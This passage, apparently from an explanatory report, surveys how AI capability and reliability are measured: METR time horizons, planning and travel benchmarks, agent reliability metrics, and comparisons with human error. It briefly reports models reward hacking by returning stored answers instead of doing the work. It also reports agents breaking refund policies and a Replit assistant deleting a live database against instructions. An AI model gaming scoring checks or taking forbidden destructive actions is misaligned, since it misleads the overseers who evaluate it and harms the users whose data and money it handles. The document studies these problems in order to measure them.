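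TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, though, since people don't forget their reasoning after each move. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

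The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers much less, about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one solved.

Training on similar games may also have contributed to the result. The foundation keeps the scored games private, but it suspects that developers' models had been trained on a great deal of material like its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the colour codes from those tests in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The score alone does not show whether similar training helped Astra.

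### Planning without written reasoning

Current models do much of their planning in a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 blog post, puts Astra's 50% time horizon when it is told to answer at once between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. The estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, was three minutes.

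The figure for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail long tasks it was never given. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37 sets of questions, which left too few difficult sets to show where its success falls off. The testers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and counted them all as failures. This lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. One reader objected that the data did not support the assumption. The testers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, but acknowledged that they needed longer tasks.

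Astra's horizon was far shorter on the puzzles that most resemble planning. It solved 70% of problems on the Tower of London, a puzzle similar to the Towers of Hanoi, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, but its horizon was only about 20 seconds. It solved 31% of sudoku puzzles, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. Even this model can plan only briefly without writing anything down. Any improvement in that ability would affect supervision as well as speed, because people cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down.

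### Travel plans and unstated needs

Travel planning is closer to office work. *TravelPlanner* (2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips, which AI agents had to plan by searching nearly four million records of flights, hotels and other details. GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of them. The agents lost track of the task, used the wrong tools or satisfied some constraints while breaking others.

By late 2025, the *TriFlow* (2025) system passed 91.1% of the 180 validation tasks. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so much of the improvement came from the software around the model, which splits the work into finding information, planning, and checking and revising the plan. Changing only the model can help much less. *TravelEval* (2026), a different travel benchmark, reports that GPT-5 was marginally better than GPT-4o, and only on some measures.

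*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by including needs the traveller doesn't state. A request might mention elderly or disabled travellers without listing the facilities they require. A plan passes only if every booking exists, the traveller can get from place to place in time, the total is within budget and the unstated needs are met. Some requests are impossible, and the agent must refuse them and give the right reason.

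GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable requests, compared with 6.6% for the median model. GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs in 46.3% of the cases where there were any, but passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time. People have verified a perfect solution to every solvable request, but this doesn't show how often a travel agent would find one. A travel agent could also call the customer and ask, whereas the models had to infer what a fixed list of facilities required.

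Even these needs are simple enough for a program to check. Corrêa and colleagues set problems with a single agent, complete information and actions that always have the same effect. ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules, but ARC Prize acknowledges that its games still have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

A conference organiser first has to decide what the event is for and whether to hold it. She learns of some constraints only after she has started, such as building work at the hotel that nobody mentioned when she booked. Other people also have their own plans. A speaker may accept and then ask for a different day, or a sponsor may offer money only if its director gives the opening talk. Choosing a research question and running a business involve similar decisions. VAL could confirm that the organiser had booked the hall before sending the invitations, but someone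 would have to talk to the members to learn that most of them would rather meet online.

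## Measuring the length of task AI can complete

A planning test stops being informative once models solve nearly every problem, and scores on the harder test that replaces it don't continue the old trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR avoided this problem by combining tasks of very different difficulty and scoring each by how long it takes a skilled person. This allows GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to be plotted on the same chart as agents that write complex programs.

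### From human times to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite behind most published horizons, has 228 tasks in 79 families of related problems. The tasks come from HCAST, RE-Bench and a collection of 66 single steps from a software developer's work. Those single steps take between one and 30 seconds. RE-Bench is at the long end, with problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

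Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longer tasks, in which a programmer has to process payments that arrive out of order, from different time zones and in different currencies, without counting any transaction twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

METR obtains these times by giving contractors the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asking them to work as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half.

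People often fail the longer tasks, as Ord's figures showed. METR had no usable measurement of how long people take for 29% of all the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then tests the model, starting with a small practice set that its staff use to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. On the main set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. The runs should take about a day, but broken tasks and software often force restarts, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

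The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, METR assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The fitting procedure finds the values that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family, so that many variants of one problem don't dominate the result.

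Suppose a model attempts four tasks, six times each, with these results:

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Chance according to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 97% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 76% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 24% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 3% |

With t in hours, the best fit has α and β both equal to about 1.15. At a 50% chance of success, the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂(t) is α/β, or 1, and the 50% horizon is two hours. At 80%, the left side is ln(4), or 1.386, which gives a horizon of about 52 minutes. No task in the example takes two hours or 52 minutes, so both horizons are estimates from a curve fitted to shorter and longer tasks.

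The S-shaped curve is a convenient choice and does not come from a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and also fits an exponential curve like the one in Ord's half-life model. The two curves gave much the same ranking of AI models and similar horizons. But the horizons depended on the human baseline and the type of task, so the study treats them as summaries of results on one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

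### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with more tasks and new testing software. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

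In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026). The later figures below are rounded, mostly as Lee gave them in April.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in January 2026 | 50% horizon after the March correction |
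|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

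The 80% horizons are again much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was about four hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period, but at only 89 days from 2024 onwards. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

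### Why the suite reached its ceiling

METR (2026) noted in its progress report for February that the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's confidence interval for the model's 50% point ran from 5 to 66 hours.

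David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The 12-hour estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

The worked example shows why these tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length. If the model had succeeded in all 24 runs, the results would fit a horizon of 50 hours or 5,000 hours about equally well, because only failures could rule out the larger number. A penalty on extreme curves would still produce a finite estimate, but that estimate would depend mostly on the penalty. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

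METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500.

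Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR regards its figure for the cost of human work as very uncertain, so the comparison is rough. But the comparison includes computing costs, which a time horizon leaves out, and it shows how much an agent gains from a larger budget.

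### How to score a run in which the model cheated

A model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to speed up a calculation might find the stored answer and return that. METR searches for reward hacking with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

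In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The two higher figures are far above the 16-hour limit, and METR warned that its estimates for the model were not robust.

The worked example can be changed to show how a few runs can have such an effect. Suppose that five of the failed runs had passed the scoring program by cheating, two on the four-hour task and three on the 16-hour task. The 50% horizon stays at two hours if the tester counts these runs as failures, and rises to about two and a half hours if the tester excludes them. Counting them as successes raises it to about 12 hours, because the model then appears to complete the longest task half the time.

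For an employer, it makes the most sense to count runs in which the model cheated as failures, because the work has not been done. But this may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have completed the task honestly if no shortcut had existed. Leaving out these runs avoids that problem, but if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds too hard, the remaining runs are easier than the full set.

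### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and the abilities that could speed up AI research and development (R&D). The full title adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

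The two figures fit the older measurements reasonably well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. At the new rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This check is rough because the 12-hour figure has a wide margin of error and comes from a different set of tasks. At the same rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

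The longer tasks remove one limit but introduce another, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, and some will give up before they finish. In the old suite, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, so the scale still rested mostly on measured times. If the estimates for the longest tasks in the new suite are double the true times, a model that can do those tasks will have a horizon that is too long by a similar factor, and running it on them more times won't correct the error.

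The reported doubling time depends on the estimates of task length being about equally accurate at every length. It would change if the proportional error grew with task length, as it might if estimators overestimated week-long projects more than one-day ones. An error of the same proportion on every task would have no effect on the doubling time, because it would shift all the horizons equally.

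### Tests of judgement

Measuring AI on checkable tasks may also overstate recent progress. Much of the improvement in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for getting results right. Developers can apply it easily where a program can check the result, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to recognise.

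METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use in their own work, and the researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's employees considered none of the designs useful.

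The same article reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal also reports both findings, but first says that no model cleared the bar. The two findings are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can meet without being worth adopting, though neither article defines it. Models have clearly improved at the task, but METR still had no AI-designed evaluation it wanted to use.

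In another test, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The two articles don't say whether those people were trained philosophers or just careful readers.

There are only a few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A week-long programming task gives a clear pass or fail each time, but when the task is to design an evaluation, researchers have to read each attempt and may disagree about it. A "borderline" result also can't be converted into hours. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tests.

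### Artificial tasks and automatic scoring

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He bases this partly on differences between the benchmark's tasks and real work, which the original paper itself lists. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require using a limited resource carefully, and in few are mistakes penalized.

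METR accepts these limits and points out that most projects that take people months require collaboration. It also asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a whole three-year project alone, or could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so results on them don't show which is true.

The evidence supports the trend in task length better than the task lengths themselves. In the original study, models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. But when Kwa and colleagues left out the very short tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. They also found a shorter doubling time, under three months, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, although the times for humans to complete those problems were estimates.

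METR reports that later work in other fields also found exponential growth, but from different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Two fields could therefore have the same doubling time while one is years behind the other.

Automatic scoring is a separate problem, because code can pass every test and still be unusable. In August 2025, METR reported that AI agents had written code that passed automatic tests but that no maintainer would have accepted. Maintainers decide which changes to include in a software project, and they also care about whether others will be able to understand and extend the code. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by the tests alone. Employers need work that somebody can use, so the time horizon relevant to them must be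 shorter than the one measured by tests alone.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Experts disagree about what causes the difference. Real tasks can be harder, but they can also be ambiguous or impossible as stated, and a person might fail those too.

### Whose working time the scale uses

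Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR says most of its contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Each task had about four attempts, so one unusually fast or slow person can noticeably change the result.

METR treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post from late November, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in these times included, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. The post also estimates that if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual testers typically differ, the horizons would be longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

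The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis has not tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, and the post had no comments when it appeared, so the results still need independent checking.

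Discarding failed attempts also makes the average recorded time too short, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

The contractors' lack of background knowledge has the opposite effect, and METR says its time estimates probably overstate how long experts need. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, by some estimates, specialists could be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task in METR's suite might then take a specialist one hour.

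Naam argues that even this doesn't explain the difference between the chart and work inside AI companies. From figures published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates 80% horizons of 16 and nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is indirect because those estimates come from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's tasks. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. His calculation is strong evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but it does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

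### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's problems but considers the whole approach flawed because it uses human time as the measure of difficulty. A task can take people a long time for reasons that barely affect a computer. Copying 500 figures by hand is slow but easy, while a model may be unable to find a subtle error that an expert spots in two minutes.

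Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely the time a task takes humans is related to its difficulty for AI. They estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI from the results of 26 models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI, which answers part of Marcus's objection for this kind of task.

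However, difficulty for AI rises very unevenly with the time a task takes humans. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's formula, the two are equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, which better predicted results they had held back from the fitting.

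*How to game the METR plot* raises a different statistical objection, arguing that the S-shaped curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend because a new model needs to solve only one more task to continue it. It adds that METR mostly includes models it expects to push the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve their models at this kind of task.

The shape of the curve affects how much one extra success changes a model's horizon. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation never uses the models' release dates, so it cannot by itself produce steady growth over time. If progress had stopped for two years, the chart would show a flat stretch. The choice of models is a more serious concern, because a chart of frontier models shows the best systems available, not the ones most people use. Training aimed at similar tasks could also raise horizons faster on METR's suite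 than on other tasks.

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mainly affects how to read the older part of the trend. GPT-4 was at about four minutes, and much of the increase from there to half an hour may have required little real improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of task length adds closer to the same amount of difficulty. The growth from GPT-5's three hours to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours falls entirely in that range.

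## Error rates in repeated trials and compared with people

Suppose two AI agents each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. The first always fails on the same fifth of requests, say those that involve a gift card. The second has a 20% chance of failing each time it handles a request. Pass^5, the average chance of handling a request correctly five times out of five, is 80% for the first agent and 33% for the second (0.8^5).

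The first agent is easier to deploy because an employer can have a person handle gift-card refunds. This advantage disappears if nobody can tell in advance which requests will be difficult.

In *τ-bench*, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, the agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up orders and has to follow the company's policy. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the only correct state. In June 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. With an independent 61% chance of success on every attempt, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o's failures therefore clustered on certain tasks but also varied from run to run, which places it between the two refund agents.

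The scoring also has faults. The program can pass an agent that broke the policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm it. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and a wrong answer key makes a competent agent appear to fail consistently. Results also depend on whether the customer speaks or types. In *τ-Voice*, a spoken version of the test, voice agents succeeded on 31–51% of single attempts with clean audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text.

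### The Princeton reliability study

Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University published the first version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* in February 2026. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often. They use twelve metrics, grouped under four headings.

| Heading | Metrics | Method |
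|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Faults injected with a 20% probability, altered formats, five paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines the two | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
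| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of the violations | A language model reads the record of each run |

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first refund agent would score 1 and the second 0.36. With only five runs per request, the second would average about 0.49, because short series of runs are often lopsided by chance.

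The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors and 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires browsing the web and working with files. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

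Results in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* varied by metric. Agents coped well with tool failures, but rewording the instructions noticeably lowered some models' accuracy. Across repeated runs, agents chose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

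Recent models have also become better calibrated, which means that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on each one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On 25 November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gave the most accurate of its 15 agents a discrimination score of 0.54, so users could not rely on that agent's confidence to decide which results to check.

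The agents on the tracker ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, which excludes safety. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover GPT-6 Astra. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Princeton has also corrected two problems in the earlier results. The original consistency formula gave a task a score of zero if its outcome varied at all. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file they had access to or in copies of the test online. Figures from the February version are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

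The reliability metrics are designed to be independent of accuracy, so agents can fail less often while their reliability score stays flat. An agent gets credit for failing in the same way every time and for expecting to fail. In June 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA listed one agent with 25.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.82, and another with 79.2% accuracy and a score of 0.84. The second agent would be far more useful to most employers.

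In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but its progress is not necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. The three doubt that it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Agents could also become so accurate that how they fail no longer matters. For high-stakes work without supervision, the three think this would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

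Tests of this size could not confirm such accuracy. An agent would need to make about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. Five runs of the 191 tasks in the Princeton study make 955 attempts. The study also used only one harness per test, and another might have produced a different pattern of failures.

### Reliability on longer tasks

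*Beyond pass@1*, a spring 2026 preprint by Khanal, Tao and Zhou, also examines how success varies with task length. The researchers gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, three attempts at each of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

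Most of the decline was in software engineering, where the average score, with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. The average in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The models' rankings also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but dropped to 66.7% on the longest, where three other models stayed at about 80% or higher. An employer who chose a model by its results on short tasks could easily choose the wrong one for long tasks.

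The times in the preprint *Beyond pass@1* are mostly estimates, and the models it tests do not include the leading commercial systems. The preprint argues for measuring repeated success, but its main results are success rates for single attempts, so they show how ability declines with task length better than they show how consistent the models are.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou also conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent. For Qwen3 30B, they predict a 33% success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and observe 22%. They assume that these tasks are about four times as long as the shortest ones. But the tasks take people at least six times as long, which would lower the prediction to 19%, slightly below the observed rate.

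### How often people make mistakes

Neither research group put people through the same trials, so their results cannot show whether agents are more or less reliable than people. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous sites estimate human error using a set of methods called human reliability analysis. One of the best known is HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s. It starts from a standard error probability for each type of task.

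| Type of task | Standard error probability |
|---|---|
| Complex task that requires much understanding and skill | 16% |
| Fairly simple task, done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine, well-practised, quick task that requires little skill | 2% |
| Changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Completely familiar routine task, done by a trained and motivated person with time to correct mistakes | 0.04% |

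The assessor then raises the error probability to account for bad conditions. A severe shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. If the assessor judges that 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1), or 5, and the error probability for a routine task rises from 2% to 10%.

These numbers are rough. Kirwan and colleagues (1997) compared known error rates with estimates from 30 assessors, who used HEART or one of two similar methods. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to find the weak point in a procedure, but not to determine whether an agent with a 3% error rate makes fewer errors than a clerk.

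Comparing HEART's 2% with an agent that fails on 20% of its tasks would also be misleading, because the 2% is for one simple action, while an agent's task may consist of dozens. Errors compound for people too, and someone who made a mistake on 2% of steps and never corrected one would complete only about 82% of ten-step tasks. People in real workplaces do better largely because they or their colleagues notice mistakes in time.

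Few agent benchmarks ask the same person to do the same task several times. The GAIA paper reported in 2023 that people answered 92% of the benchmark's questions correctly, but a single success rate, for people or agents, doesn't show how consistently they would succeed if they repeated a task. METR's testers often failed the longer tasks, but their results show how much people differ from one another, not whether the same person would succeed twice. Repeating a task with a person is awkward because the person remembers it, whereas an agent can start each run with no memory of the last one.

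People have been quite inconsistent when researchers asked them to repeat a judgement. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. An agent that changes its answer between runs may therefore be no less consistent than the expert it would replace, but nobody can tell without testing both.

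### Crashes per million miles

The most extensive comparison of human and machine errors comes from driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the robotaxis' crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

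Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so independent data matter. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used claims data from the insurer Swiss Re, although some of them also worked for Waymo. They found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had. The average human driver is arguably an easy standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. When the comparison included only recent car models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. That comparison still includes drunk drivers, which is reasonable if robotaxis replace a cross-section of drivers, but less so if they replace sober professionals.

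The safety engineer Philip Koopman has pointed out that Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to settle whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Crashes in the US kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Any death would increase the required distance.

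### Missed cancers and wrong diagnoses

In medicine, the largest trials have mostly compared clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every X-ray. With AI, the system rated the risk and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The share of false alarms was almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it.

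Finding more cancers could mean finding harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which the earlier screening may have missed. According to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The results showed that screening with AI was not worse, but did not show that it prevented interval cancers.

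Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a more general use of AI in 15 clinics in Nairobi, over 39,849 patient visits. A language model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who did not. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran the study with Penda Health, which operates the clinics.

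The driving and screening studies are convincing because the tasks are narrow and the researchers counted crashes and cancers, which matter in themselves, over a very large number of trials. Office work rarely has a unit like the mile for comparing a person's record with a machine's, and many office errors leave no trace as clear as a crash report. A general agent may both draft contracts and reconcile accounts, and a low error rate on one task is weak evidence of a low rate on the other. Its developer may also replace the underlying model within months, before anyone has collected enough cases to measure its error rate.

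Both systems also had human support. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for guidance, and radiologists made the decisions in the Swedish trial. Neither result is evidence that a general agent working alone would make fewer mistakes than a person.

### Severity, detection and shared mistakes

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, whether they are misspelt names or deleted databases. If one agent makes a $10 mistake on 2% of refunds and another makes a $5,000 mistake on 0.1%, the first will cost about $200 per 1,000 refunds and the second about $5,000, although the second makes a twentieth as many mistakes. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), it is common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite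 instructions not to.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how soon someone notices it. An agent that stops with an error message causes a delay, while a refund of $540 instead of $54 goes unnoticed until someone checks the accounts. Agents that are poor at telling their correct results from their wrong ones make this worse because they report both with the same confidence.

The harm errors do also depends on whether they happen together. Imagine 1,000 copies of an agent that each process one order a day, with an error rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, about ten orders go wrong each day, and hardly ever more than 20. If all the copies share a weakness that a rare type of input triggers, there may be no errors for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but a team that can repair 20 orders a day would easily handle the independent errors and be overwhelmed by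 1,000 at once.

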